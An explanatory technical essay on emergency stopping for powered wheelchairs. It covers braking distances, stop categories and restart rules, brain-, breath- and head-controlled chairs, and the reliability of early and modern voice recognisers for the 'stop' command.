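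Cooper (1998), in *Braking electric-powered wheelchairs*, measured stopping distances for eight chairs with a crash-test dummy as the rider. The chairs took an average of 1.66 metres to stop when the joystick was released and 0.89 metres when the power was cut, which was the most abrupt of the three braking methods. If the chairs started at the same speed each time, cutting the power slowed them almost twice as hard as releasing the joystick.

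The brakes slow the wheels and the seat, but the rider's body keeps moving until something slows it too. Friction and a belt hold the pelvis, while the trunk hinges forward at the hips. Cooper's dummy could not brace against this, so the experiment was harsher than reality for riders with working trunk muscles but fairly realistic for people with a paralysed trunk. The dummy fell most often when it had neither a seat belt nor legrests.

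Harder braking can also tip the whole chair forward. If the centre of mass of chair and rider is 0.6 metres above the ground and 0.3 metres behind the front wheels' contact points, the back wheels begin to lift at a deceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared, which is 0.3/0.6, or half, of the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted rider on a smooth seat with a friction coefficient of 0.3 would start to slide sooner, at 2.9 metres per second squared.

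Category 1 is gentler, but it depends on a working motor controller. Universal Robots' *Glossary* therefore reserves category 0 for cases where a controlled stop may no longer be possible, such as a fault in the safety-related parts of the control system. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* reports that the American standard for industrial machinery allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision, even though a sudden loss of power can cause or worsen injuries when heavy parts are moving.

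A wheelchair can use both. The stop request tells the motor controller to slow the wheels, and it also starts a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, 1.5 seconds. If the controller works, a chair moving at walking pace has already stopped gently by then. If it doesn't, the springs apply the brakes when the power is cut, but the chair may already have rolled more than two metres. A separate circuit that measures wheel speed could cut the power sooner if the speed fails to drop.

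Self-driving software can escalate in a similar way. In the Autoware Foundation's free software for automated vehicles, a comfortable stop can turn into an emergency stop, but not the reverse. Software also switches the vehicle from normal commands to these stops, so the vehicle needs another way to brake if the computer running all this software crashes.

### How far the chair travels

Whether a stop comes early enough depends on distance. Suppose the chair moves at speed v and the brakes begin to act t seconds after the stop request. During this delay, the chair covers v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers (v/2)·(v/a), or v²/(2a). The total is:

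d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the chair travels 0.30 metres before it brakes and 0.75 metres while it brakes, or 1.05 metres in all.

On a downhill slope of 6 degrees, the gradient ISO specifies for testing most outdoor wheelchairs, gravity accelerates the chair forward at 9.81 × sin 6°, or about 1.03 metres per second squared. The same braking force therefore slows the chair by only about 0.47 metres per second squared. The table assumes that the chair holds its speed during the delay.

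| Stop request | Delay | Distance on the level | Distance on a 6-degree descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with a direct path to the brakes | 0.2 s | 1.05 m | 2.7 m |
| Spoken command, recognised at once | 1.0 s | 2.25 m | 3.9 m |
| Spoken command, missed and repeated 1.5 s later | 2.5 s | 4.5 m | 6.1 m |

On a slope steeper than about 9 degrees, this braking force would not stop the chair. Halving the speed shortens the stopping distance more than a faster switch does. At 0.75 metres per second with a 0.2-second delay, the chair stops within 34 centimetres on level ground and about 75 centimetres on the slope.

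These values are realistic for a walking pace. *Development of a New Negative Obstacle Sensor for Augmented Electric Wheelchair* (Favey, Farcy and colleagues, 2021) reports braking distances for a commercial chair carrying a 70-kilogram user on flat ground. The chair took 0.665 metres to stop from 3 kilometres per hour and 1.22 metres from 6.4. A straight line between these points gives 1.06 metres at 1.5 metres per second, almost exactly the calculated figure. At 10.5 kilometres per hour, however, the chair needed 2.2 metres, while the formula with the same delay and deceleration gives 3.4. The controller apparently slowed the chair harder from higher speeds, so designers should measure the deceleration at each speed instead of assuming one value.

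The stopping distance also limits how fast a chair may go with a given sensor. Favey and colleagues' sensor checks for drop-offs about one metre ahead, which would be enough up to roughly 5 kilometres per hour, but they limited the chair to 3 kilometres per hour to leave a margin. The ultrasonic sensors on the modified chair in *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces* detect objects within 1.2 metres. In the examples above, a chair with that range would stop 15 centimetres short of the object on level ground but hit it on the descent.

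A controller that measures wheel speed can compensate for a slope. *New Control Techniques for Wheelchair Mobility* (Seamone and Schmeisser, 1981) describes a chair for people with high spinal cord injuries, who steered it with a lever under the chin. The lever set the speed of the wheels instead of the force of the motors, which was the usual method. A sensor on each motor shaft measured the actual speed, and the electronics corrected any difference from the speed the rider had set. When the rider released the lever, the chair slowed down by itself, even downhill.

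With strong enough motors, such a controller can keep the stopping distance on a descent close to that on level ground. But it can fail dangerously if the wire from a speed sensor breaks and the reading falls to zero. A simple controller then adds more and more current, as it would for a chair stuck at a door threshold. A second speed measurement or a limit on the current can protect against this.

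### A wheelchair steered by monkeys' brain activity

An experimental wheelchair shows how these parts work together and where they leave gaps. In *Direct Cortical Control of Primate Whole-Body Navigation in a Mobile Robotic Wheelchair* (Rajangam, Tseng and colleagues, 2015), two rhesus monkeys learned to drive the chair to a grape about two metres away. Electrodes recorded roughly 150 neurons in each animal, and a computer in the room translated the neurons' activity into forward and turning speeds. It sent these by radio to a small computer on the chair, which passed them to the motor controller.

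The researchers removed the joystick, original motor controller and electromagnetic brakes from a commercial wheelchair, and left all braking to a new motor controller. This controller stopped the chair if it received no commands for one second, or if an obstacle blocked the wheels and the motor current reached 50 amperes. A prominent manual switch on the chair cut the power to the wheels. The room computer also tracked the chair with a ceiling camera and rejected commands that would have taken it out of a permitted area.

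The watchdog was independent of the computer that interpreted the brain signals, so it still worked if that computer crashed or the radio link was lost. Communication failed so often in two sessions that Rajangam and colleagues had to exclude them. They excluded another session because the decoder, the program that translated the brain signals, was badly trained and biased towards driving backwards, an error that a watchdog can't catch.

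The permitted area could catch it, but the same room computer enforced this limit and ran the decoder. If the camera tracking had frozen while the decoder kept working, the chair could have driven into a wall, and the limit on motor current would have stopped it only after contact. An independent strip of bumper switches around the chair, wired to the motor controller, would have removed most of this risk.

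The manual switch is the weakest part of the design. Without spring brakes, the chair coasts when the power is cut. If we assume for illustration that friction slows it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it would roll another 20 centimetres from the experiment's top speed of 0.28 metres per second, and 5.6 metres from a speed of 1.5 metres per second. On a 6-degree descent, it would speed up by about 0.8 metres per second every second. Somebody also had to reach the moving chair to use the switch. There was a separate radio control, but the researchers describe it as a means of moving the chair between experiments.

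The design was still reasonable for a flat room, mainly because the chair was so slow. It rolled at most 28 centimetres before the watchdog acted, and a 200-kilogram chair moving that slowly has about 8 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 225 joules at 1.5 metres per second. Rajangam and colleagues hope such control will one day restore mobility to severely paralysed people, but a chair for that purpose would need its spring brakes refitted before it was used near a ramp.

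### Riders who cannot press a button

People who cannot use their hands often drive with their breath or head. Quantum Rehab, another wheelchair manufacturer, describes a common set-up in which a hard puff into a tube means forward, a hard sip means reverse, and soft puffs and sips turn the chair. Nobody can keep puffing for the length of a corridor, so these chairs usually drive in latched mode, which keeps the chair moving until it receives another command and so removes the dead-man switch.

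Invacare requires an external stop switch on every chair with latched driving, in which the chair keeps moving after a command ends. When the rider switches the chair on in this mode, it does not move until someone presses the stop switch and the electronics register it. A timeout also stops the chair if no new command arrives. The dealer sets the length of the timeout, and each steering command restarts it. With a ten-second timeout, a chair moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 15 metres without any sign that the rider was still in control.

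A sip can also stop the chair, but its effect depends on the mode. In the simplest of Invacare's latched modes, any command in the opposite direction stops the chair. In the modes that raise and lower the speed in steps, an opposite command of less than one second only lowers the speed by one step. In cruise control, the rider stops the chair by giving two short commands in the direction of travel. A rider who is frightened or has too little breath for a one-second sip may only slow the chair when trying to stop it. The external switch is safer because it does the same thing in every mode.

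For breath-controlled chairs, this switch can be a small lip switch on the mouthpiece. It uses no air, so it should still work if saliva blocks the breath tube, a problem Invacare warns about. But it is only partly independent of the driving control, because both depend on the rider's mouth. If a coughing fit or a bump knocks the mouthpiece away, the rider loses the steering and the stop at the same moment, and a latched chair keeps moving until the timeout.

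Head controls can keep a chair moving when it should stop. Invacare's head array has sensors in the headrest that respond when the head comes within 6 millimetres, and the centre pad drives the chair forward. Without latching, the chair stops when the rider lifts their head away. But a rider who faints may slump back against the centre pad and keep the chair moving. Water near the sensors can also set the chair in motion, so the company forbids driving with wet hair.

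A stop should use a different part of the body and a different circuit from those used to drive. A rider who drives by voice could stop with a switch beside the head, and one who drives with the head could use a switch at the knee, if the knee moves reliably. A puff switch is a poor backup for a voice-controlled chair if the rider has weak breathing muscles, because fatigue weakens speech and breath together. Clinicians have little evidence to guide these choices. The SCIRE Project's *Power Wheelchair Driving Controls*, a review page on spinal cord injury research, notes that few studies have examined how well driving controls work.

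Some riders can control only one movement, so they must use it both to drive and to stop, and no wiring can make the two independent. If the rider can sustain the movement, the chair can require it continuously and stop when it ceases. If the rider can't, the chair needs obstacle and drop-off sensors with their own path to the brakes, a low speed, or somebody nearby with a stop control.

An attendant's stop can be a button on the back of the chair or a radio transmitter. The button is simple, but the attendant has to stay within reach. A transmitter that sends a signal only when somebody presses it fails without warning when its battery runs out or the chair leaves its range. It should instead send an "all clear" several times a second, and a watchdog on the chair should stop the chair when the signal ends. The drawback is that the chair halts whenever the attendant walks too far away, perhaps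 on a road crossing. ISO warned in 1996 that people may confuse active and inactive stop devices when a control can be disconnected. An attendant could similarly pick up another chair's transmitter and press a working stop button that has no effect on the chair in front of them.

### Starting again

The design must also cover restarting, because a chair can injure somebody when it starts moving again. Suppose a bystander presses the stop button because the rider's sleeve has caught on a door handle. The navigation program keeps sending "forward" because its destination lies ahead. If the chair starts moving as soon as somebody releases the button, it pulls the rider's arm.

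ISO's 2015 standard therefore requires an intentional human action to reset an emergency stop, and the reset itself must not start the machine. An engineer quoted in Control Design describes restarting as a separate, intentional command. Designers can still get this wrong with a single setting, because Schneider Electric's safety software offers both an automatic restart after the button is released and a block that prevents it. If the chair has several stop buttons, the 1996 standard also requires the machine to stay still until somebody has reset each one that was pressed. Otherwise a rider could drive off while the attendant was still freeing the sleeve.

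Ordinary wheelchairs have a related protection. According to Permobil's *User manual Compact Joystick R-net* (2009), a chair will not drive if the rider pushes the joystick while switching the chair on. The rider first has to release and centre the stick. Invacare's head array similarly blocks driving if the rider's head is too close to a sensor at switch-on.

This check is much less useful when a program supplies the joystick signal. The program can send "neutral" during the check and "forward" half a second later. A self-driving chair therefore needs a "go" signal from a person, sent in a way the program cannot imitate. The program should also discard its old commands and recheck the chair's position and surroundings, because people may have moved the chair or stepped in front of it.

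A restart can also hide a fault. If the computer overheats and its watchdog stops the chair, the computer may work again after a minute and fail again on the next ramp. The watchdog circuit should count the stops it triggers and, after two or three within an hour, block self-driving until someone has examined the chair.

Strict rules for resetting can strand a rider who cannot use their hands. ISO requires a human action but doesn't require that it be done by hand, so the rider could use a head switch, for example pressing once to reset and again to drive. The second press should come after a pause, since a spasm might produce two presses in quick succession. After a collision, it may be better to let only a helper reset the chair, because the rider often can't see what is under the wheels.

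A helper who releases the brakes to push the chair must keep it from rolling. On a 6-degree slope, a 150-kilogram chair with a 70-kilogram rider pulls downhill with about 225 newtons, roughly the weight of a 23-kilogram suitcase. If the helper lets go before re-engaging the brakes, the chair rolls away, and the stop button can no longer apply them.

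## What did early voice-controlled and neural-network wheelchairs show?

Engineers have put speech recognisers on wheelchairs since at least 1977. Early recognisers could distinguish fewer than a hundred words and often confused them. Designers therefore had to decide what the chair would do after a missed or false command. Some tried to prevent these errors, while others accepted that they would happen and looked for a safe response.

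### Matching words to one rider's voice

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a wheelchair that responded to 35 one-word commands, some for the chair and some for its robotic arm. According to NASA's *Voice Controlled Wheelchair* (1977), the rider trained a minicomputer by repeating each word several times, and it then recognised the words only in that rider's speech pattern.

This description fits a template recogniser, the usual affordable type at the time. Holmes (1987), in *Voice Input for the Disabled*, explains that such a machine reduces a sound to a set of measurements and compares them with a stored description of each word. If, for example, the differences add up to 12 for "stop" and 30 for "forward", the rider probably said "stop". If even the closest word differs by 40, the machine can reject the sound as matching no word.

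Matching commands against one voice gives some protection against false commands from bystanders, but it makes missed commands more likely when the rider's voice changes. *VA/Stanford Rehabilitation Robotics R&D Program* (Van der Loos, 1995) describes this problem with a voice-controlled robotic arm for people with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). With the template recognisers of 1980, any change in how users said a word had a major effect on recognition, and often nobody could tell what had changed. The recogniser also confused "home" with "phone", so users could replace "phone" with "telephone".

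Holmes tested a commercial recogniser at a centre for disabled children in Adelaide and separated its errors into rejections and substitutions. In a rejection, the recogniser finds no match, so a wheelchair would miss the command. In a substitution, it picks the wrong word. If it mistakes "stop" for "forward", the wheelchair misses one command and follows a false one. In tests with able-bodied adults, rejections tended to decrease with practice, while substitutions stayed at roughly the same level. If the same is true of wheelchair riders, practice will make the chair respond more often but won't much change how often it does the wrong thing.

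*Voice controlled wheelchair* (Clark and Roemer, 1977) described a chair that responded to only eight words, among them "forward", "slower" and "right", which left the system fewer words to confuse. A feedback controller held the chair's speed and direction, so the rider did not have to correct every small drift by voice. In laboratory tests with experienced speakers, the system recognised more than 90 percent of the words, and background noise made little difference.

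### A second word before the chair moves

New York University's 1980 patent *Wheelchair mounted control apparatus* describes a chair that needs two spoken words to start. The rider first says a function word, such as "forward" or "left", and a lamp shows which word the recogniser has picked. The chair does not move until the rider says "go" or "jog". If the rider says "left" and the lamp for "right" comes on, the rider can say "erase" and try again. The words "stop" and "brake" take effect immediately, without a second word.

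The patent suggests using a recogniser from Threshold Technology. Two of the company's employees, Grunza and Cohen (1977), had already described a 99-word system that let severely disabled people use a telephone or write messages. Its users could also check each input on a display before it took effect.

The second word makes false starts much rarer. Suppose the recogniser mistakes one overheard remark in 100 for a function word, and one in 100 for "go". If the two errors are independent, a pair of remarks sets the chair moving once in 10,000 cases. However, the rider's own commands also fail more often. With 90 percent recognition, both words get through only 81 percent of the time, so almost one attempt in five fails. A failed start delays the rider by a few seconds while the chair is standing still. A two-word stop command would fail just as often while the chair was moving, so it makes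 sense to exempt "stop" from the two-word rule.

The difference between "go" and "jog" also affects safety. After "go", the chair moves until the rider says "stop" or "brake", whereas after "jog" it moves for a preset time of 0.2 to 2 seconds and then stops by itself. At half a metre per second, the longest jog covers one metre. "Jog" suits small movements beside a bed or a table, but crossing a hall with it would take dozens of commands.

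The apparatus also blocks some sequences of commands, such as "reverse" while the chair is moving forward. If it does not recognise a word, it lights a reject lamp and the chair carries on as before. A rider watching the pavement may not see the lamp, and if the rejected word was "stop", the chair keeps moving. The patent therefore adds a switch beside the head that stops the chair and turns off the controls, and breath tubes that can take over from the voice control.

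### How a small neural network classified a word

By the 1990s, some researchers had replaced the templates with neural networks. Baek, Kim and colleagues at Inha University in South Korea trained a network to recognise the Korean digits zero to nine and a set of basic wheelchair commands (*A Study on the Voice-Controlled Wheelchair using Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognition Neural Network*, 1993).

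The program first has to find where the word begins and ends. Baek and colleagues used an established method that measures how loud the signal is and how often it crosses zero. Counting zero crossings helps detect a hiss like the "s" in "stop", which is quiet enough for loudness alone to miss but makes the signal swing back and forth very quickly.

The program then cuts the word into short slices and describes each slice with a few numbers. Baek and colleagues used 16 numbers, from a method called linear predictive coding. It predicts each sample x(t) of the sound from the 16 samples before it:

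x(t) ≈ a₁·x(t−1) + a₂·x(t−2) + … + a₁₆·x(t−16)

The values of a₁ to a₁₆ that give the best prediction depend on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, so they differ between an "o" and an "s".

In a simple network of the period, a word might consist of 20 slices with 16 numbers each, or 320 numbers. Each unit in a middle layer multiplies all 320 numbers by its own weights, adds the results, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Each output unit does the same with the values from the middle layer. Each word has one output unit, and the network selects the word with the highest output. With 20 middle units and 15 words, the network has 6,700 weights. These start random, and the training program adjusts them slightly after each recorded word so that the correct output rises and the others fall. Baek and colleagues' spatio-temporal network was a variant designed for patterns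 that unfold over time, so the order of the slices matters.

One of the neural network's outputs is always the highest, even if the rider has only coughed. The designer can have the program ignore the highest output if it is below, say, 0.7, but training has shaped the outputs only for sounds like those in the recordings, so a cough can still score 0.9 for "forward". A template recogniser has a more direct way to reject a cough, because it measures how far the sound is from every stored word.

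Baek and colleagues report a recognition rate of over 90 percent, about the same as Clark and Roemer's 16 years earlier. The languages, speakers and vocabularies differed, so we can't tell from these figures which method was better, but adding a neural network did not by itself make errors rare.

Researchers at Reading University used a neural network for a task in which errors are far less dangerous than in driving a wheelchair. Times Higher Education's *Manner of speech helps disabled* (1995) describes a small neural computer, worn on a belt or attached to a wheelchair, that learned its owner's speech. It controlled household equipment such as televisions and curtains, not the chair itself. A false command might close the curtains at the wrong time.

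Ha, Tran and Dissanayake (2005), in *A wavelet- and neural network-based voice interface system for wheelchair control*, concentrated on the steps before classification. They used a wavelet transform, which shows how the frequencies in a sound change over time, to find the pitch of the voice and the start and end of each word. A neural network then classified the resulting features. They tested the recognition of several commands in the laboratory with male and female speakers. The network can't recover sound lost in the earlier steps, so if the program cuts off the quiet "s" in "stop", the network has to classify "top".

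Other researchers used neural networks to drive wheelchairs. Simpson lists a chair from the University of Plymouth whose neural-network controller followed set paths through an art gallery for a month. A chair at the Chinese University of Hong Kong used a network to turn sensor readings into driving commands, so it could repeat routes it had been taught. Dangerous commands are harder to block in advance with a driving network than with a word recogniser, which chooses from a short list of words. The designer can rule out dangerous sequences of those words, as in the New York University patent, but may not anticipate every dangerous combination of speed and direction that a network could produce.

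### Stopping after an unrecognised word

Daniel Nolan's patent *Wheelchair voice control apparatus* (1998) treats recognition errors more carefully than any other work from this period. The rider records reference commands in a training session, and the computer compares later sounds with them without using a neural network. The commands can be in any language, and people who can't form words can use coughs or hums.

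Nolan first tries to keep out other people's voices, such as a caregiver saying "forward" to somebody else. A throat microphone rests against the rider's larynx and picks up vibrations directly, and a cover shields it from surrounding sound. The rider can also put a parked chair to sleep by voice, after which it responds only to "wake-up". The designer should allow this only when the chair is standing still. Otherwise "stop" could have no effect until the rider has said "wake-up".

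The chair also accepts fewer commands when it is moving. While it drives forward, it accepts only "stop", "go right" and "go left". The last two each turn it by 7.5 degrees. A misheard "stop" can therefore cause a slight turn but not a sudden reverse.

Each command has a backup with a different sound, such as "halt" for "stop" and "march" for "forward". Nolan also proposes that an exclamation such as "Oh, no" should stop the chair, because a frightened rider may shout that before thinking of the correct command. This is sensible, but the computer might not recognize the shout. The rider has to record the exclamation in a training session, probably in a calm voice, and fear can change the pitch and speed of speech. Nolan also suggests that the computer could require the pitch to match the recording, which would make this problem worse.

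Another rule in the patent makes up for much of this weakness. If the computer does not recognise a command while the chair is moving, the chair stops after a short time (Nolan suggests 0.6 seconds) and an alarm sounds in the rider's earphone. A distorted "Oh, no" or a hoarse "stop" therefore stops the chair even though the computer has not understood it.

Suppose a recogniser gets 90 of 100 spoken stops right, rejects eight, and mistakes two for other words. In the New York University design, all ten errors leave the chair moving. In Nolan's, the eight rejected words also stop the chair, so only the two mistaken words fail to stop it. A chair moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 90 centimetres during the 0.6-second delay before it starts to brake, but repeating the word would take longer.

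This rule also causes unwanted stops. At the same 8 percent rejection rate, a rider who gives 200 steering commands a day would stop unintentionally 16 times, perhaps once on a road crossing. Nolan allows for a version in which the chair waits for another command before it stops. This would prevent many of the unwanted stops, but each second of waiting adds a metre and a half of travel at that speed.

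The rule also works only if some sound reaches the computer. If the microphone slips off the throat or its cable breaks, the computer detects no unrecognised command, so the chair keeps moving. A designer could prevent this with a simple watchdog that stops the chair whenever the microphone signal goes completely flat.

Nolan provides two stops that work without the voice, in case the whole system fails, including the recognition software. One is a switch that the rider operates with a slight head movement, and the other is a sip-and-puff control. As in the New York University patent, a second press of the head switch turns the controls back on, so a spasm that jerks the head twice could undo the stop.

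### Steering with one word every two seconds

Voice control would be seriously limited even if speech recognition were perfect. Simpson and Levine (2002), in *Voice control of a powered wheelchair*, point out that the voice has too little bandwidth for frequent small adjustments to speed and direction. A joystick user makes these adjustments continuously. Van der Loos found that users of the robotic arm could give at most one word every two seconds. A chair moving at 0.7 metres per second travels 1.4 metres in that time.

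*NavChair* (Simpson, Levine and colleagues, 1998) lists nine voice commands for the wheelchair, including a "soft" turn of about 10 degrees and a "hard" turn of about 20. A rider who turns in 10-degree steps can end up as much as 5 degrees off the desired direction, depending on the starting angle. At 5 degrees off, the chair drifts sideways by 8.7 centimetres per metre. The NavChair is 63.5 centimetres wide, so an 81-centimetre doorway leaves just under 9 centimetres on each side. A chair that is centred one metre before the door but 5 degrees off would touch the frame as it arrived.

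Simpson and Levine proposed that the rider give the general direction by voice while the chair's sensors and computer make the fine adjustments. They tested this by having able-bodied people drive a powered wheelchair by voice, with and without the navigation assistance. Because both conditions used voice control, the comparison isolates the effect of the assistance. But tests with able-bodied people cannot show how the chair would perform for a rider whose voice is weak or tires quickly.

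Assistance should also reduce recognition errors, because the rider needs fewer words. If a trip takes 40 commands without assistance and 10 with it, a recogniser that is right 95 percent of the time will make an average of two errors on the unassisted trip and half an error on the assisted one. Assistance helps less with the stop command, because near a staircase that the sensors can't detect, the rider still has to say "stop" at the right moment and the recogniser still has to identify it.

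A more recent experiment supports the point about bandwidth. In *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces*, two volunteers attempted a set of wheelchair skills without automated navigation. They scored 93.3 and 86.6 percent with a head control but only 63.3 and 66.6 percent with voice commands. The paper cites an earlier study by Boucher and colleagues, in which wheelchair users with a voice interface and an automated system averaged 94.8 percent. The size of the difference between the studies means little, because the newer one had only two volunteers and the two used different chairs and people. The volunteers also said they were glad to complete the tasks without help from the system, which is a reason not to automate more than the rider needs.

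The voice can also be used as a continuous signal. In *Hum-Power Controller for Powered Wheelchairs*, one processor analyses the frequencies of the rider's humming to control the chair smoothly. A second processor recognises words with hidden Markov models, a statistical method that estimates how likely each word in the vocabulary is to have produced the sound. The developers built a prototype on a commercial wheelchair. If such a chair moved only while the rider hummed, the hum would also serve as a dead-man switch, but the chair would stop whenever the rider took a breath.

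### Three missed stops and a "whoa"

*Relational Interface for a Voice Controlled Wheelchair* (Tellex, 2005) describes a simulated wheelchair that responded to spoken phrases such as "take a right". It used Sphinx, a statistical speech recogniser, and a program that interpreted the recognised words. In a sample session, the user says "stop" three times. The chair gives a confused beep after the first attempt and a sad one after the third, but it keeps moving until the user says "whoa".

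Tellex had added "whoa" because the recogniser had trouble with unvoiced fricatives, hissing sounds made without vibrating the vocal cords, such as the "s" in "stop" and the "f" in "forward". The vocal cords vibrate throughout "whoa", which gives the recogniser a stronger signal. Nolan's "halt" is weaker in this respect because it begins with a breath and ends with an unvoiced "t". A designer could record each rider saying several candidate words and keep the two that the recogniser confuses least.

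The beeps signalled an error, so the user knew to try another word. On a real chair, they would not have been enough. If the user says one word every two seconds, "whoa" comes six seconds after the first "stop", and a chair moving at one metre per second has travelled six metres by then. The program evidently detected that it had failed to recognise something, and under Nolan's rule that alone would have stopped the chair after the first attempt.

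Tellex's program also recognized "go forward" but not "forward!", because its grammar did not include the shorter form. People in a hurry tend to leave words out, so the stop command in particular should work in every short form a rider might use.

### How often would a rider's "stop" fail?

A recognition rate that sounds high can still mean frequent missed commands. If a rider says "stop" 50 times a day and the recogniser catches 99 percent of these commands, it misses one every two days, or about 180 a year. *Mobility Enhancement for Elderly* (2014) describes a speech-controlled wheelchair with an accuracy of 75 to 80 percent and argues that 90 percent would be sufficient. At 90 percent, the recogniser would miss five of this rider's stop commands every day.

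The rider can repeat the command, and the benefit of this depends on whether the attempts fail independently. If p is the chance that the first attempt fails, and r is the chance that a repeat fails after a miss, then the chance that n attempts all fail is:

P = p × rⁿ⁻¹

If the system recognizes 90 percent of stop commands and attempts are independent, the chance that a first attempt fails (p) and the chance that a repeat fails after a miss (r) are both 0.1. Three attempts in a row then fail once in 1,000 times, or about once every 20 days for a rider who stops 50 times a day. But if each repeat after a miss fails half the time, r is 0.5, and all three attempts fail once in 40 times, which is more than once a day for the same rider.

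The second assumption is probably closer to reality, because the user repeats the word in the same hoarse voice and through the same microphone. Repeating the word can even make recognition less likely, because people who aren't understood tend to speak louder and stretch the word, which makes it less like the version they recorded. Holmes and Van der Loos did not measure r, but the sensitivity to small changes that Van der Loos describes makes independent failures unlikely.

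A backup word helps because it removes part of the common cause of failure. If the system misses "stop" because of its "s", "whoa" may still work. If "whoa" fails 20 percent of the time after a missed "stop", both attempts fail once in 50 times, compared with once in 20 when the rider repeats "stop". A backup word does not help when the microphone is broken, because that blocks every word.

Most missed stops do no harm, because the rider usually has room to try again. If one stop in 1,000 is so urgent that only the first attempt counts, the rider has an urgent stop every 20 days. A recogniser with 99 percent accuracy would miss an urgent stop about every five and a half years, and one with 90 percent accuracy would miss one about every 200 days. These figures assume that the recogniser works as well in an emergency as at other times. If the rider's fear makes it miss ten times as many commands,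 the 99 percent recogniser would also miss an urgent stop about every 200 days.

### Missed stops and false stops

A designer can nearly always reduce missed stops by making the recogniser less strict. It then accepts sounds that only roughly resemble "stop", including some that were never meant as commands. In the table's invented example, a rider says "stop" 50 times a day and the microphone also picks up 2,000 other words.

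| Setting for "stop" | Stops missed | Other words taken for "stop" | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 0.1% | 5 a day | 2 a day |
| Medium | 2% | 1% | 1 a day | 20 a day |
| Lenient | 0.5% | 5% | 1 every 4 days | 100 a day |

The lenient setting would make the chair almost unusable. A better microphone can improve both columns at once. If a throat microphone cut the other words from 2,000 to 100, the lenient setting would cause only five false stops a day.

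The right setting depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the rider meant "stop", M the harm from missing a real stop, and F the harm from a false one. If the chair stops, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If it carries on, the expected harm is p × M. It should therefore stop when:

p > F / (M + F)

If a missed stop is 99 times as harmful as a false one, the chair should stop as soon as the probability exceeds 1 percent. In the middle of a road, a false stop is much more dangerous. If a missed stop is only three times as harmful there, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

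For "forward", by contrast, a false command is more harmful than a missed one, because it can push the chair into somebody, while a missed one delays the rider by a few seconds. If the false command is nine times as harmful, the recogniser should be at least 90 percent sure before the chair moves. Using one threshold for the whole vocabulary is therefore a mistake, although it is the easiest to program. The New York University design achieves a similar effect without probabilities by requiring two words to start and one to stop.

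The team behind the VA/Stanford robotic arm was very lenient about what counted as a stop command. Van der Loos reports that the arm stopped at a calm "stop", at a more excited "STOP!", and at any loud noise. That was reasonable for an arm fixed to a table, because a false stop only delayed the task, and the user could resume it where it had stopped. A wheelchair with the same rule would halt on a crossing whenever a driver sounded the horn. It could instead slow to half speed after a loud or doubtful sound and wait for the next word. This would make a missed stop command less dangerous and keep the chair moving if the sound was not a command.

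### Whose voices did the tests measure?

These projects showed that a small vocabulary is enough to drive a wheelchair and that practised speakers can get nine words out of ten recognised. They provide much weaker evidence about whether a stop command would be recognised in an emergency. Clark and Roemer measured their rate with experienced speakers in a laboratory, and people in such tests know which word they are about to say and have nothing to fear if it isn't recognised. The tests did not include speech from riders who were hoarse after a day of talking or frightened by an approaching kerb.

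Holmes also found that the recogniser's performance varied greatly from person to person, and the disabled children in the trials were more satisfied with other ways of entering data. Tellex admits that the simulated chair worked better for its author, who had learned to speak as the recogniser required, than for new users. None of the four people who tried it used "take a right" successfully. An average can hide such differences. If nine riders have a recognition rate of 99 percent and a tenth has 59 percent, the average is 95 percent, but the tenth rider can't safely use the chair.

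Some researchers tested their wheelchairs outside the laboratory. NASA's chair went to a hospital in California for testing, and Gao, Nishihara and Yoshidome (2002), in *The Field Test of a Voice Controlled Wheelchair*, tried theirs in a home for older people. Such tests expose a recogniser to other voices and to older speakers. But emergencies are rare in these places too, so even a long field test may include very few stop commands from frightened users. Simpson and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the NavChair had not yet been formally tested with its intended users.

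Small tests with calm speakers are still common. In *Advancing Assistive Robotics* (2026), researchers in Bangladesh tested a wheelchair with 20 patients aged 50 to 80 and report that it responded to a spoken "stop" in 100 of 100 trials. This is encouraging, but a recogniser that misses 3 percent of stops would get the same score in about one in 20 such tests. At 50 stops a day, it would miss three every two days on average. The joystick stopped the same chair in only 95 of 100 trials. Since releasing a joystick involves no speech recognition, the prototype or the test procedure must have had some other problem, and researchers should investigate it before anyone relies on the speech result.

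A more informative test would measure recognition of "stop" separately from the other words and include the conditions in which it is likely to fail. Researchers could ask riders to shout the word, say it at the end of a tiring day, and repeat it after a deliberate miss, which would provide an estimate of r. The tests could use a stationary chair, without putting anyone at risk.

Three teams using different speech recognisers all decided that the user needed a way to stop the machine without speaking, so they do not seem to have trusted voice control alone. The New York University and Nolan patents both include a head switch and a breath control, and the VA/Stanford arm had one panic switch near the user's cheek and another for nearby staff. Patents and design descriptions cannot show how well these controls work.

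## Can today's speech and language models be trusted with the stop command?

Speech recognisers have improved greatly since the 1990s, when those on wheelchairs got about nine words in ten right from a small vocabulary. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports that two current models that transcribe unrestricted English got 2.8 and 5.7 percent of words wrong on recordings of people reading books aloud. But a stop command differs from dictation because the chair has to recognise one short word within a fraction of a second, even if the rider slurs or shouts it, and must not brake by mistake during the hours between commands.

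### Two ways to detect a spoken "stop"

A keyword detector is a small neural network that runs continuously and estimates the probability that someone has just said a particular word or phrase. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (Saladukha, Koriabkin et al., 2025) describes one that the technology company Yandex developed for smart speakers. It cuts the sound into 25-millisecond slices, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and represents each slice as 40 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. It updates the probability after each slice. The basic model takes up 3.4 megabytes and needs less than a fifth of one processor core in the speaker, so a similar detector could run on a wheelchair without an internet connection.

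A transcription model turns a whole stretch of speech into text, and another program searches the text for "stop". OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used example, has about 1.55 billion trained values in its large version, some 2,000 times as many as the Yandex detector. Its encoder converts the sound into numbers, and its decoder writes the text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the sound and the text so far. The earlier text helps with a request like "take me to the kitchen", where it makes "kitchen" more likely, but a single shouted "stop" has no other words around it.

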